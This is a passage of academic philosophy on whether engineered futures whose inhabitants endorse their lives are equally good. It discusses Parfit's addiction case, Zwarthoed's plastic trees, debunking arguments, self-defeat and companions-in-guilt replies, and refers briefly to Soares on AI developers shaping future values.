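Critics cannot claim that the symmetry objection leads to both skepticism and indifference at once, because the two are incompatible. If the objection establishes skepticism, nobody is justified in believing that the inhabitants' approval determines how good a future is, so the argument that all self-endorsing futures are equally good fails. Both conclusions would follow if the objection's premises contradicted each other, but so would every other conclusion. A critic can still say that the objection leads to skepticism on one reading and indifference on another,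 as long as she makes clear which reading she is attacking.

### Satisfaction made to order

Anyone who measures a future by its inhabitants' satisfaction assumes that satisfying a desire is worth something even when somebody installed the desire so that it could be satisfied. Parfit tests this assumption by imagining an addictive drug. After one injection, a woman will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but the desire becomes very painful if she doesn't fulfil it within an hour. She has all the drug she will ever need, and her life is otherwise unchanged.

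According to what Parfit calls Summative theories, how well the addict's life goes depends on all her desires added together. Fulfilled desires count in favour of her life and unfulfilled ones count against it, in proportion to their strength. She always mildly regrets her addiction, but every morning she fulfils a very strong desire for the drug, so these theories imply that the drug has improved her life. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to see what she has gained.

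Parfit rejects the obvious amendment, which is to ignore desires that a person would rather not have. He argues that someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to stop and would rather not have that desire either, so the amendment implies that the pain cannot be bad for them. He prefers Global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of a life considered as a whole. The woman would prefer not to be an addict, so on these theories the drug does her no good.

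The two kinds of theory differ in how they assess C. During a contest, a man in C may desperately want the pain to stop, and on Summative theories that desire counts against his life. On Global theories it makes no separate difference, because he already took the pain into account when he concluded that a life of contests was worth having. Someone who judges C by its inhabitants' preferences therefore still has to decide which of those preferences to use.

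Unlike the people of B and C, Parfit's addict regrets what happened to her. Suppose the injection also made her delighted to be an addict. She would prefer her old life before the injection and her new one afterwards, much as Parfit would be content with either evening. If the stronger preference wins, a large enough dose makes addiction the better life for her. The drug case is therefore a good objection to adding up installed desires, but a planner can avoid that objection by installing approval of the whole life.

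Other cases in Parfit's essay are harder for the planner. In one, taken from John Rawls, a man wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he knows he could do important work in mathematics. In another, a man most wants to cause other people as much pain as he can without being caught. If fully informed preferences settle what is good for someone, these lives could be best for the men who want them. Some philosophers reply that real people, once informed, would never want such things. Parfit thinks this reply inadequate, because anyone who admits that the theory gives the wrong answer in imagined cases has already abandoned it for those cases. The reply is even weaker when engineers can produce people with any desires the engineers choose.

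Engineers could make their task easier by choosing desires that nothing could frustrate, such as the desire that two and two make four. Hemmerich (2023) argues in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that such desires are a problem for theories that explain well-being in terms of desire satisfaction.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, denies that creating satisfied desires ever adds value in itself. Like the defender of the tie, he assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied. He argues for *antifrustrationism*, the doctrine that having a satisfied preference is, other things being equal, as good as having no preference at all. For example, giving water to a thirsty man does him good, but making a man thirsty and immediately giving him water leaves him, as far as his preferences go, no better or worse off than before.

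Antifrustrationism doesn't help to defend the tie. It holds that satisfied preferences add nothing, so only frustrated ones can make a difference. The people of B want nothing that they don't have, so B is exactly as good as an empty planet. The people of A lose friends and fail to find things out, and those of C want their pain to stop. If all these preferences count, both A and C are worse than B and the empty planet. Many people would reject the theory because it implies that a thousand splendid years with one boring afternoon are worse than no life at all. But then they need to explain why it is worth creating a desire together with its satisfaction, and Parfit's drug example suggests that it isn't always.

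Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that humans should engineer their own extinction if this would free the planet's resources for artificial creatures with better lives. His argument requires that creating good lives adds value, which Fehige denies, and that some lives are better than others. Someone who thought all endorsed lives were equally good would have no reason to replace people who already endorse theirs.

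### Plastic trees

Environmental philosophers have argued about installed preferences since 1973, when Martin Krieger asked in *Science* what was wrong with plastic trees and guessed that there was "very little wrong with them". He thought that people's experience of nature depended on their society, and that artificial trees could make most people feel they were in nature. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974). He objected to policy analysis that considers only human wants, and argued that choices about nature also shape what people come to want.

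Zwarthoed, in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, develops a version of the case from the political philosopher Brian Barry. In it, earlier generations have wiped out every plant and animal, but machines do everything that plants and animals once did for human survival. People are as well off materially as today's Western middle class. They walk on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing, and they are perfectly content. Barry thought that something horrible would have happened to people who did not miss the real things. Zwarthoed notes that some readers have taken Krieger to be spelling out what follows if only satisfied preferences matter, while others have thought the same conclusion refutes that idea.

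She also considers whether people might have an inborn love of nature that would prevent such contentment. The evidence she cites better supports an inborn fear of animals and plants, and it suggests that culture and education shape people's liking for nature. So she doesn't rely on the claim that future people would miss the trees.

Barry suggested that each generation should leave its successors' options open. Zwarthoed finds that this needs refining, because a world without golden-cheeked warblers might have the same number of options if it had a vaccine for the common cold instead. Counting options also makes choosing whether to brush one's teeth before or after a shower as important as choosing a career. If a set of options is instead as valuable as the option a person likes best, the proposal goes back to measuring satisfied preferences, and one option would be enough for someone whom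 engineers had taught to like it.

Zwarthoed draws on Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, on which a person needs an adequate range of options as well as certain mental abilities and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz's example of someone without such a range is a man trapped in a pit with enough food and water to live out his life but only trivial choices. Options must also be varied enough to let a person exercise all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to exercise, such as movement, the senses, imagination and affection. Zwarthoed argues that people should be able to develop these capacities fully if they wish, and that living nature may help them do so in ways that artefacts cannot.

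Her evidence for this last claim is suggestive at best. In one experiment she reports, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing indoors, but she allows that designers might reproduce the effect artificially. She finds more promise in the idea that nature gives people clearer feedback about what they can control. She also acknowledges that existing studies compare people with more or less contact with nature in a world where it is still available, which is not the comparison her case requires.

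Applying Raz's test to future B raises a problem that doesn't arise with the world of plastic trees. In that world, earlier people changed the surroundings and let preferences adapt, but nobody removed the drive to explore or imagine. B's engineers could have removed it. If the test uses the drives that B's people have, a life of the same tasks and meals every day may pass. If it uses the drives of present humans, B fails, but a defender of symmetry will ask why present human nature should set the standard for people who don't share it.

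### The case for deferring to the inhabitants

There are still reasons to defer to future people. Barry calls it "presumptuous" and unfair for present people to pre-empt their successors' choices by securing for them the chance of a good life as present people conceive it. Zwarthoed explains his complaint as one about respect. Future people will be able to choose, examine and revise their own ideas of a good life, and a generation that left them only what its favourite way of life required would treat that ability as if it didn't matter. Future people will also know from experience what their lives are like, which present people can only guess at.

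History also gives some support to deference. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had fixed their morals for two thousand years. He fears that the developers of advanced AI might one day be able to do something similar, and he wants the future to be great "on its own terms". Someone today who is glad that the Romans had no veto over her values should hesitate to claim a veto over other people's.

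The Roman case supports humility more than indifference. If the Romans had succeeded, people today would presumably be glad of that instead, so their being glad doesn't by itself show that things turned out well. Soares doesn't rely on their being glad. He believes moral progress is real and wants to hand the future to a process that allows moral growth, and he would hardly describe the process that produced C that way.

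Respect for people's ability to revise their values also favours some futures over others. It counts against B, whose engineers made sure that nobody would wish for anything else. The usual reasons for trusting people's verdicts on their own lives are also weaker when the person making the choice determined what those verdicts would be. A restaurant owner who learns that his customers are happy has learned something about his cooking. If he had designed them to be happy with whatever he served, he would learn from their praise only that the design had worked.

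A more cautious form of deference avoids many of these problems. Present people could refuse to create any future whose inhabitants would detest their lives, and count the inhabitants' approval as one important consideration among others when choosing between the rest. This would exclude D without making A, B and C equally good. Present people would still have to decide what the other considerations are. One commenter on Soares's post thinks this is unavoidable, because no procedure for letting values change is neutral, and whoever picks a good one will use their own values to pick it. The commenter doesn't consider this a big problem.

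## The view that the objection defeats itself

When a defender of the symmetry objection tells present people that it is arbitrary to judge the future by their own values, she is making a value judgment herself. She probably learned it from parents and teachers she did not choose, as most people learn to share and take turns. Suppose the engineers of C had also made its people think it obvious that everyone should put their own values first. Those people would find her complaint baffling, and by her own reasoning she could not claim more authority for her view than for theirs.

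In steps, the argument is:

1. No value judgment with unchosen causes has authority over a rival judgment that also has unchosen causes.
2. The judgment that people may not privilege their own values has unchosen causes.
3. The judgment that they may privilege them also has unchosen causes.
4. So the judgment that people may not privilege their own values has no authority over the judgment that they may.

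Someone who prefers A to C can then ignore the objection without making any mistake that its defender is entitled to point out. A critic who argues this way only has to show that the objection removes the support for something it relies on, not that evaluative skepticism is false.

This doesn't make the objection's conclusion false. Machuca's *Global Evolutionary Arguments* uses the philosopher Richard Fumerton's distinction between two kinds of self-refutation. An argument is formally self-refuting if its conclusion contradicts its premises, as in "My brother is taller than I am, so I have no brother." It is epistemically self-refuting if the truth of its conclusion would leave nobody justified in accepting its premises. Suppose a woman reads in an encyclopaedia that a machine generated every entry in it at random. If that is true, the entry gives her no reason to believe it. But it might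 still be true, so she would be unwise to look up the dose of a medicine there. If the symmetry objection defeats itself, it does so epistemically.

### Three possible targets

Critics can direct the charge at the objection's moral premise, at its epistemic premise or at the act of asserting it.

The moral premise is that anyone who favours her own values over other people's owes them a justification. This premise is the easiest to attack, because it is the sort of judgment that the objection discounts. People commonly favour their own children and their own group without feeling that they owe anyone a reason, so much of the demand for impartiality probably comes from teaching.

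The epistemic premise is that people should give up a belief when they learn that an off-track process produced it. This is a rule about what to believe, not about what is fair or worth having. The charge of self-defeat succeeds against it only if rules of belief are open to the same doubts as values.

A defender who asserts the symmetry objection to people today seems to present herself as knowing what she says, although her own argument implies that she doesn't. Her assertion may be faulty for that reason without the argument itself being faulty. For example, a librarian who shouts that nobody may speak in the reading room breaks the rule, but the rule still applies.

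The charge against assertion achieves little, as a dispute about evolutionary debunking shows. Fabio Sterpetti conceded that scientific reasoning does not track the truth, and that debunking arguments don't either because they are broadly scientific. He concluded that the debunker's position is at least coherent. Kyriacou (2016), in *Are Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Self-Debunking?*, replies that if people should assert only what they know, Sterpetti presents himself as knowing something through reasoning that he thinks cannot track the truth. If he claims only a justified belief, it is hard to see what justifies it. If he admits that he doesn't know it, he gives others no good reason to accept it. This is awkward for Sterpetti, but it doesn't show that scientific reasoning tracks the truth.

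### Kyriacou's self-debunking problem

Kyriacou's main argument concerns the epistemic premise. Debunkers often conclude that there are no moral facts because such facts fit badly with an evolutionary account of the mind. But facts about whether a belief is justified are normative too, since they concern what someone ought to believe. If debunkers deny all normative facts, they must deny these as well. Then no belief is justified, including the belief in evolution from which the debunkers began. Kyriacou takes this to reduce their position to absurdity, because the evidence for evolution is very good.

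Kyriacou's argument assumes that facts about justification, if there are any, do not reduce to facts of some other kind. The philosopher Chris Heathwood thinks they do. He holds that calling a belief reasonable is just saying that it is probable given the evidence, which is a descriptive matter. A debunker who agrees with Heathwood can reject objective values and keep facts about reasonable belief. Kyriacou doubts this but sets it aside. He also sets aside constructivism about justification, after asking why anyone should accept the authority of rules that people made up. He concludes only that debunkers need to explain what they think makes a belief justified.

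The problem is milder for the symmetry objection. Its defender claims only that unchosen causes deprive certain judgments of authority, so she can accept that there are facts about value and justification. Even if her opinions about justification lose their support, some of her other beliefs may remain justified. A small child can be justified in believing it is raining without having any opinion about what justification is.

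Kyriacou tests his charge of self-defeat on two reconstructions of debunking arguments. One is Kahane's schema, whose epistemic premise is that evolution does not track evaluative truth. Kyriacou argues that this premise is itself evaluative, so the argument undermines it too. A debunker could reply that evolution happens to track this one evaluative truth, but Kyriacou dismisses that reply as ad hoc.

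The premise may not be evaluative, though. The claim that a stopped clock doesn't track the time only describes the clock. The evaluative step comes afterwards, in the conclusion that nobody should rely on it. Kyriacou's criticism seems to apply to that step rather than to the premise. This is still a problem for the debunker, because she needs the step to reach her conclusion.

The other reconstruction comes from Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins, who want to debunk some kinds of belief and vindicate others. Their test is whether beliefs of a given kind were useful to our ancestors partly because they were true. Beliefs about rivers and predators pass, because true ones kept people alive. Griffiths and Wilkins extend this approval to science. Moral and religious beliefs fail, because they could have been useful whether or not they were true. They call the test the Milvian Bridge, after the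 battle in 312 that the emperor Constantine supposedly won because Christianity was true, although his soldiers' faith could have raised their morale just as much if it had been false.

Kyriacou objects that the test fails by its own standard. Its truth can hardly have helped people in the Pleistocene, who were too busy surviving to think about it. He considers the reply that Newton's law of gravitation didn't help them either, and that people worked out both the law and the test with abilities that did evolve to be reliable. He answers that this doesn't help if there are no facts about justification. The reply seems stronger than he allows, at least for a debunker who has not denied such facts. He also points out that Griffiths and Wilkins rely on many other norms, such as consistency and fitting beliefs to the evidence, and it is not clear that these pass the test.

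### Rini's regress

A more modest debunker might criticise only a few values. According to Yeo (2020) in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Regina Rini thinks even this leads to trouble, because showing that a process fails to track the moral truth requires further moral judgments, which also need checking.

One of her examples is an experiment by Liao and colleagues, who asked people about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The side track loops back to the five, so they survive only if the trolley hits the one person. People's answers depended on whether they had read a different trolley case first. A debunker can conclude that these answers do not track the moral truth, because the order in which someone reads two cases cannot change what is right.

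Rini asks how the debunker knows this. She thinks he generalises from particular moral judgments, such as that whether a false promise is wrong cannot depend on whether one reads about it first or second. She compares him to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders. The experimenter can watch whether the cat pounces on spiders and ignores balls of dust, but only if he can tell spiders from dust himself. If the debunker's own moral judgments resemble the ones he has discredited, he has some reason to distrust them too. To check them he needs more moral judgments, which may also resemble the discredited ones, and so on. Rini concludes that he never has suitable grounds for his debunking argument.

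The symmetry objection runs into this regress when its defender tries to show that engineering is an off-track process. She may say that C's engineers only wanted entertainment, and would have installed a love of the contests whatever the contests were worth. This assumes that entertaining the engineers is not what makes a contest worthwhile. Most people would accept that assumption, but it is a judgment about value that she got from her upbringing. If she doubts her upbringing, she will need some other judgment about value to settle those doubts. Katia Vavova has turned a related thought into a dilemma for debunkers.

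Yeo thinks debunkers can stop the regress because some debunking arguments don't start from moral judgments. For example, O'Neill argues against trusting moral judgments influenced by sympathy, because sympathy is a poor guide to who is in pain. People attribute less pain to members of other groups, and they sympathise with robots. Similarly, if C's engineers had believed that the contests hardly hurt, someone could criticise their decision by pointing to the injuries, without first judging what a victory is worth.

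Debunkers may also be able to appeal to intuitions about the concept of morality, such as the intuition that what is right does not depend on the order in which someone reads the cases. Rini replies that this is not a matter of concepts, since some pairs of "if" statements both seem true in one order but not in the other, and moral truths could conceivably behave similarly. Her reply shows that debunkers could be wrong about order, but it is less clear why they should have to rule that out before relying on a judgment that nobody has given them a specific reason to doubt. The regress works only if each new set of judgments closely resembles the discredited ones, and the intuition that order doesn't matter is not much like a snap judgment about a trolley case. Yeo also suggests starting from the intuition that two situations cannot differ morally if they are alike in every other way, an intuition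 Rini's reply does not address.

### Chappell's slide

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that limited forms of skepticism, such as skepticism about values alone, tend to undermine themselves just as unlimited ones do. For example, anyone who claims that nobody can justifiably believe anything cannot justify that claim. In *Self-Undermining Skepticisms*, Chappell (2015) argues that Street's case against objectivism depends on a principle he calls genetic debunking. Under this principle, someone should give up a belief if she learns that factors insensitive to the truth caused it and she has no independent grounds for thinking it reliable.

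Chappell then applies the principle to belief in the principle itself. People can coherently deny it. It is an abstract philosophical claim, so its truth doesn't affect what happens in the world, including what anyone believes, and no one seems to have independent grounds for thinking that beliefs about it are reliable. So by its own standard, nobody should believe it. He suspects that any skeptical principle abstract enough to threaten objective values will have the same defect.

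Street can reply that genetic debunking is true for a person if it follows from that person's own outlook, which is much the same as her view of values. Chappell answers that she then needs it to follow from the outlook of everyone she argues against. He claims to have worked out a coherent objectivist outlook that does not imply it.

Chappell is willing to give up genetic debunking altogether. A commenter on his post describes meeting a man who believed, because of a vision, that the world was about to end. The commenter asks whether, if genetic debunking is wrong, the man can say that it is irrelevant how much meth he had taken. Chappell admits that this sounds awkward. He would dismiss the prophecy because it was very improbable to begin with and visions are poor evidence for such things, and he thinks the drug is irrelevant. Many people would find that hard to accept. The drug matters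 because it explains the vision even if the world is not about to end.

The pizza queue example does little to help a defender of symmetry, though, because the cause of the man's belief was unrelated to whether the belief was true, as well as being unchosen.

### Borrowing the opponent's premises

The defender can answer the charge by saying that she never endorsed the premises herself. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant's references because friends wrote them, and the tenant points out that friends also wrote the landlord's glowing reviews. The tenant can make this point even if she thinks friends write good references, because it relies only on the landlord's view that they don't.

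Many people who dislike C dismiss its inhabitants' approval because engineers put it there. The defender of symmetry can use their assumption that unchosen causes discredit a value to show that their own values are discredited too. The assumption also discredits her sense of fairness, but that doesn't matter because she has not relied on it. Machuca notes that skeptics have argued this way since antiquity, and quotes the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who thought a skeptic "quite within his rights in assuming science in order to refute science".

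This answers the charge but narrows the objection, which now applies only to people who accept the borrowed assumption, and they can respond by dropping it. It does not apply to a woman who dislikes C because the contests hurt and who has never cared how C's people came to love them. Even against present people who do accept the assumption, the defender can no longer say that they may not rank A above C, only that their own standards forbid it.

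### Relying on epistemic premises alone

The defender could instead stop appealing to fairness and keep the rule that people should give up beliefs from sources that don't track the truth. If her objection discredits only judgments about what is good or worth having, it doesn't discredit a rule about belief.

Whether the rule is safe depends partly on how people came to accept it. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, points out that researchers know a fair amount about why morality evolved but very little about why rules of belief did. Scientists generally think that moral instincts spread because they helped people cooperate, so there is some evidence that their function was not to find objective moral truths. No comparable research supports debunking the rules of belief, but Koon warns debunkers against relying on this lack of research. Perhaps those rules spread because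 they helped people form true beliefs about their surroundings, or because they helped a tribe agree on its customs and religion. Under either hypothesis, they did not evolve to reveal objective truths about justification.

The defender of symmetry can't rely on the details of evolution, because her objection depends only on the fact that nobody chose the causes of their values. Nobody chose the causes of their rules of belief either, so to exempt those rules she has to say what makes them different. Some philosophers argue that we must accept both values and rules of belief or reject both.

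Succeeding would also weaken her conclusion. Without the moral premise, she can conclude that present people have no justified belief about whether A is better than C, but not that it would be unfair of them to build A. Someone with no justified belief that tea is better than coffee does nothing wrong by making tea.

### Going round in circles

The remaining reply is that an argument can defeat itself and still undermine other beliefs. The woman with the encyclopaedia should not go back to trusting the entries about medicine just because the entry about the machine is unreliable. In discussions of skepticism, this problem often takes the form of a cycle. Suppose a present person thinks that C is worse than A.

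1. She trusts her value judgments, including the principle that judgments with unchosen causes have no authority.
2. She applies the principle to her judgment about C and gives that judgment up.
3. She notices that the principle is also a judgment with unchosen causes, so she gives up the principle.
4. Without the principle, she has no reason to distrust her value judgments, so she trusts them again.
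5. The principle is one of them, so she is back where she started.

Machuca describes a similar loop in an argument by Alvin Plantinga. Plantinga argues that people who believe both in evolution and in a purely natural world have a reason to doubt their own faculties, and so to doubt everything they believe, including these two beliefs. If they reply that they should then doubt that reason too, they recover their original beliefs, which give them the same reason for doubt again. Plantinga suggests that after repeating this a few times, they may want to give up and play backgammon, as Hume did.

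Some simple arithmetic shows where the cycle might end. Let *t* be the degree to which the woman trusts her value judgments, from 0 to 1. Suppose she would trust them to degree 0.9 if she had never thought of the principle, and that the principle reduces her trust in proportion to how far she trusts the principle. Since it is one of her value judgments, she trusts it to degree *t* as well. Each time round, her new level of trust is

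0.9 × (1 − *t*).

Her trust starts at 0.9, falls to 0.09, rises to about 0.82, falls to 0.16 and rises to 0.75. The swings shrink, and it eventually settles at 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. If she had begun with complete trust (1 instead of 0.9), she would swing between complete trust and none forever. The numbers are invented, and trust may not work this way. But on this model, even if her trust settles, it ends up much lower than it started.

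Koon defends the same point with an imaginary drug called Stopsucarin, which distorts all of a person's normative reasoning, including reasoning about what to believe, without giving any sign of it. Eric has just reached conclusions about several difficult moral questions when he learns that someone has dosed him with the drug. He sensibly suspends judgment about those questions. But the rule he followed, that people should not trust impaired judgment, is also a product of his drugged reasoning. If the rule's self-defeat removed his reason for doubt, Eric could reject the rule and keep all his new opinions, which is absurd. Losing confidence in the rule just gives him one more thing to be unsure about. Koon adds that Eric ought to suspend judgment even though he can't be confident that he ought to.

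Koon suggests two ways a self-defeating argument could still undermine a belief. It may be enough that the argument's principle seems true to Eric, provided that it seems true because it is true. Or the argument may only draw Eric's attention to his evidence, which undermines his opinions by itself.

The second explanation shows that Eric has more reason for doubt than present people get from the symmetry objection alone, because he can read on the bottle what the drug does. If he knew only that he had swallowed something he didn't choose, he would have much less reason to abandon his opinions, and present people learn little more than that from the objection. They can therefore leave the cycle at its second step by denying that an unchosen cause is a good reason for doubt, and they don't need the self-defeat argument to do so. If they accept that an unchosen cause is a good reason for doubt,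 the self-defeat argument won't restore their confidence.

A commenter on Chappell's post thinks a person can be unjustified both in disbelieving the principle, because their other norms support it, and in believing it, because the principle itself rules that out. Chappell calls this an awkward position and would rather do without the principle.

Critics may still accuse debunkers of inconsistency for using a rule of belief that their own argument threatens. Koon replies that this charge applies only to debunkers who think rules of belief are objective. A constructivist, who thinks such rules depend on people's attitudes and practices, can easily explain how people know about them. Someone who thinks all norms are illusions can present the argument as evidence that the norms people accept conflict with one another, which is unsurprising if evolution produced them without selecting for consistency.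 Neither answer suits a defender of symmetry who claims that privileging present values is unfair whatever anyone thinks.

### Machuca's suspension of judgment

Machuca considers a debunking argument that applies to all beliefs. Its premises are that natural selection shaped all of our ways of forming beliefs, that selection favours only survival and reproduction, and that false beliefs can be as useful for those as true ones. Its conclusion is that nobody is justified in believing that their faculties are reliable. The argument is epistemically self-refuting, because anyone who follows it uses those faculties.

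The opposite argument is that true beliefs are generally more useful, so selection probably made our faculties reliable. But anyone who argues this way also uses those faculties, and so assumes what she wants to prove. Machuca thinks that this argument is circular, that the one it opposes defeats itself, and that neither is rationally better. He suggests that, by the standards non-skeptics profess, someone who believes in evolution should suspend judgment about whether anyone is justified in trusting their faculties.

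He calls this attitude Pyrrhonian, after the ancient skeptics who suspended judgment instead of asserting that knowledge was impossible. When a careful argument from plausible premises defeats itself, most people blame the argument. Machuca raises the possibility, without asserting it, that the fault is in reason, which may undermine itself when people push it far enough. He says that suspending judgment is how he happens to react, perhaps because of his philosophical training or his evolutionary hardwiring, and doesn't claim that it is correct.

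A Pyrrhonist asserts so little that it is hard to show that his position defeats itself. But he also cannot tell a woman who prefers A to C that her preference is wrong, or that she should suspend judgment as he does. He can report that he has no settled view about the three futures, and if C strikes him as horrible, he can report that too.

### The three futures after self-defeat

If the self-defeat argument succeeds, present people can prefer A to C without first justifying themselves to the defender of symmetry, though they still need a reason to prefer A. The people of C gain the same freedom. If a visitor from A told them to stop favoring contests because engineers had made them love contests, they could reply that nobody chose the causes of the visitor's scruples either.

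In the comments on his post, Chappell accepts that people on both sides may reason in this way. He imagines a demon that was very likely to give someone crazy mathematical beliefs and bad habits of reasoning, but by luck didn't. She goes on to prove Pythagoras's theorem. He thinks she can reasonably believe the theorem and infer that the demon spared her, because she really is reasoning well, even though her deluded counterparts would draw the same inference from their nonsense. On this view, a present person who judges that the contests are not worth the pain may trust that judgment if it is correct. The people of C would say the same about their own judgment, and the self-defeat argument does not establish which side is right.

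The argument also does not remove doubts that have a more specific basis. The contentment of B's people is still poor evidence that their life is good, because their engineers would have made them content however dull the life was. The same kind of doubt can apply to present people. If researchers found that people greatly overestimate how bad past injuries were because of how memory works, anyone who condemned C based on remembered pain would have to reconsider.

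## The view that other beliefs would fall too

Nobody chose the evolution and upbringing that led them to count as they do, trust their eyes or believe what the evidence supports. If value judgments lack authority because their causes were unchosen, these other beliefs seem to lack it too. Critics of the symmetry objection can therefore make a *companions-in-guilt argument*, which defends one kind of belief by showing that the case against it applies equally to another kind that people can't reasonably give up.

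With K standing for the other kind of belief, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Parity premise:* If unchosen causes deprive value judgments of authority, they also deprive beliefs of kind K of authority.
2. *Companion premise:* Beliefs of kind K have authority, although nobody chose their causes.
3. So unchosen causes do not, by themselves, deprive value judgments of authority.

Suppose a colour-blind man and his sister disagree about whether two socks match. Neither chose the genes that gave them their eyes, but her opinion deserves more trust. A defender of the symmetry objection will reply that tests can show that she sees a difference he misses, and that nobody can show anything similar about values. If so, colour vision is a poor analogy for values, because it has a kind of support that they lack.

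The charge of self-defeat left open whether the objection's conclusion is true. A successful companions argument would go further by showing that unchosen causes don't have the effect the objection depends on.

### Rules of belief

In *The Normative Web* (2007), the philosopher Terence Cuneo uses rules of belief as the companion. He argues against the *moral error theory*, which holds that there are no moral facts and that all moral judgments are therefore false. Error theorists usually object to moral facts because such facts would be *categorical*, meaning they would hold whatever anyone wanted. But facts about what people ought to believe seem categorical too. It is unreasonable for a man to believe that his lottery ticket will win, even if he longs to win and does not care whether his beliefs are accurate.

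In *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, Cowie (2014) examines the usual reasons for thinking that facts of this kind exist. One is that denying them seems self-defeating, since if nobody has a reason to believe anything, nobody has a reason to believe the denial. Another is that without reasons for belief nobody would know anything, and it is hard to deny knowing, for instance, that one is having a thought. Cowie grants that such facts exist and that they share every feature of moral facts that troubles error theorists, but he still thinks the argument cannot work.

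A school rule illustrates his objection. Suppose a school bans eating in class but lets a diabetic pupil have a biscuit when she needs one. Her hungry classmate can't argue that her exemption frees him from the ban, because she has a special reason that he lacks. Similarly, if we accept facts about reasonable belief because denying them is self-defeating, that reason doesn't extend to moral facts, which someone can deny without defeating himself. The parity premise then fails.

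If the classmate is diabetic too, he may eat, but he only needs to mention his own diabetes. Similarly, we might accept facts about reasonable belief because it is absurd to say that no belief is better justified than any other. We could equally say that it is absurd to find nothing wrong with torturing babies for fun. That may be a good argument against the error theory, but it doesn't need rules of belief. Cowie concludes that any argument for the companion either fails to carry over to morality or makes the companion unnecessary.

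Cowie compares the first of these outcomes with a debate about numbers. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that people should believe in numbers, even though numbers have no effects, because science needs them. They did not conclude that things without effects are unproblematic in general, and their argument gave no support to the parts of mathematics that science doesn't need. Zhou and Borchert call Cowie's objection the Special Property Argument, since he claims that the companion survives only because of a property that morality lacks.

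In *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, Cosker-Rowland (2016) replies that the strategy can work if moral reasons and reasons for belief are fundamentally the same relation. Suppose a man refuses to believe in debts because nobody can see or weigh them. If he accepts that Ann owes Bob five pounds, he can no longer reject Carl's debts for that reason. He may still doubt that Carl owes anyone money, but he needs a different reason. If the comparison is fair, accepting reasons for belief removes a general objection to moral reasons without showing that any particular moral judgment is true.

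Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, defends the strategy by arguing that nobody can coherently deny that there are categorical reasons for belief. He compares the denial to saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." His argument would make the companion more secure, but Cowie could accept it and reply that one can still coherently say that the contests in C are worthwhile.

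Cuneo anticipated a worry like Cowie's. He argued that people who form theories with limited evidence need concepts that are partly moral, such as carelessness, dishonesty and lack of courage, so anyone who accepts the facts that inquiry requires must also accept some moral facts. Cowie questions nearly every step of this and adds that it is a direct argument for moral facts that needs no analogy. Cuneo's argument would also be of little help in ranking the three futures, because a scientist in C could be scrupulously honest with her data and still attend the contests.

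*No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes that recent objections to its way of rejecting the argument do little to persuade people who already deny that categorical norms exist. Such people can treat rules of belief as advice for anyone who wants to believe the truth, much as a recipe is advice for anyone who wants a cake.

The symmetry objection is more vulnerable to this argument than the error theory because it relies on a claim about what unchosen causes do. Its defender could borrow Cowie's reasoning and say that unchosen causes remove a belief's authority unless people cannot do without the belief. But a hiker's need for her only map doesn't make the map accurate. Likewise, if unchosen causes removed the authority of rules of belief, needing those rules would not restore it.

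The hiker example also shows that critics can't establish the companion premise merely by pointing out that nobody can stop using rules of belief. They must claim that people are justified in relying on those rules. Most people will find that claim more obvious than any principle about unchosen causes, which is a good reason to reject the principle.

### Arithmetic

Joyce thinks that moral beliefs are unjustified but that elementary arithmetic is safe. He says he would consider an argument against moral beliefs reduced to absurdity if it also showed that nobody is justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. So he accepts the companion premise for arithmetic and has to deny parity. His reason for denying it is that nobody can explain how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true, whereas he thinks we can explain how moral beliefs helped them without assuming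 that those beliefs are true.

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argued in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that the evolutionary challenge to objective morality is equally a challenge to objective mathematics. His *Debunking Arguments* restates the comparison with an example. Two of our ancestors are hiding behind bushes, with one lion to the left and one to the right. The first ancestor believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and stays where he is. The second believes that 1 + 1 = 0, walks out and gets eaten. It looks as if the first survived because his arithmetic was correct.

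Clarke-Doane replies that a fact about lions is enough to explain what happened. If there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two lions. Despite the word "two", this sentence doesn't refer to any numbers. With L for "is a lion nearby", the claim that there are exactly two lions nearby means

∃x∃y (Lx ∧ Ly ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Lz → (z = x ∨ z = y))).

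"There are two lions nearby" means that there is a lion x and a different lion y, and every lion nearby is one or the other. By contrast, "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers. Someone who doesn't believe in numbers can accept everything in the story about the lions. Like Street's account of why parents think they should care for their children, the story explains the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that it's true.

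Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that a fact about lions explains only why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped people with lions. People with this belief presumably did better with cliffs and everything else too, and this general advantage needs a general explanation. Clarke-Doane could appeal to a logical truth about all properties, rather than just the property of being a lion. But he admits that this takes him into second-order logic, and many philosophers find our knowledge of second-order logic as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. He suggests alternatives, including a sentence pattern with a blank for "lion" or "cliff".

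Leng (2020), in *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle*, defends arithmetic differently. Hume's Principle holds that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one. If every lion pairs off with one of an ancestor's hands and no hand is left over, that settles that she has as many hands as there are lions. Leng argues that this principle is a conceptual truth, so debunkers can't intelligibly imagine the facts about numbers being different while our evolved responses stayed the same.

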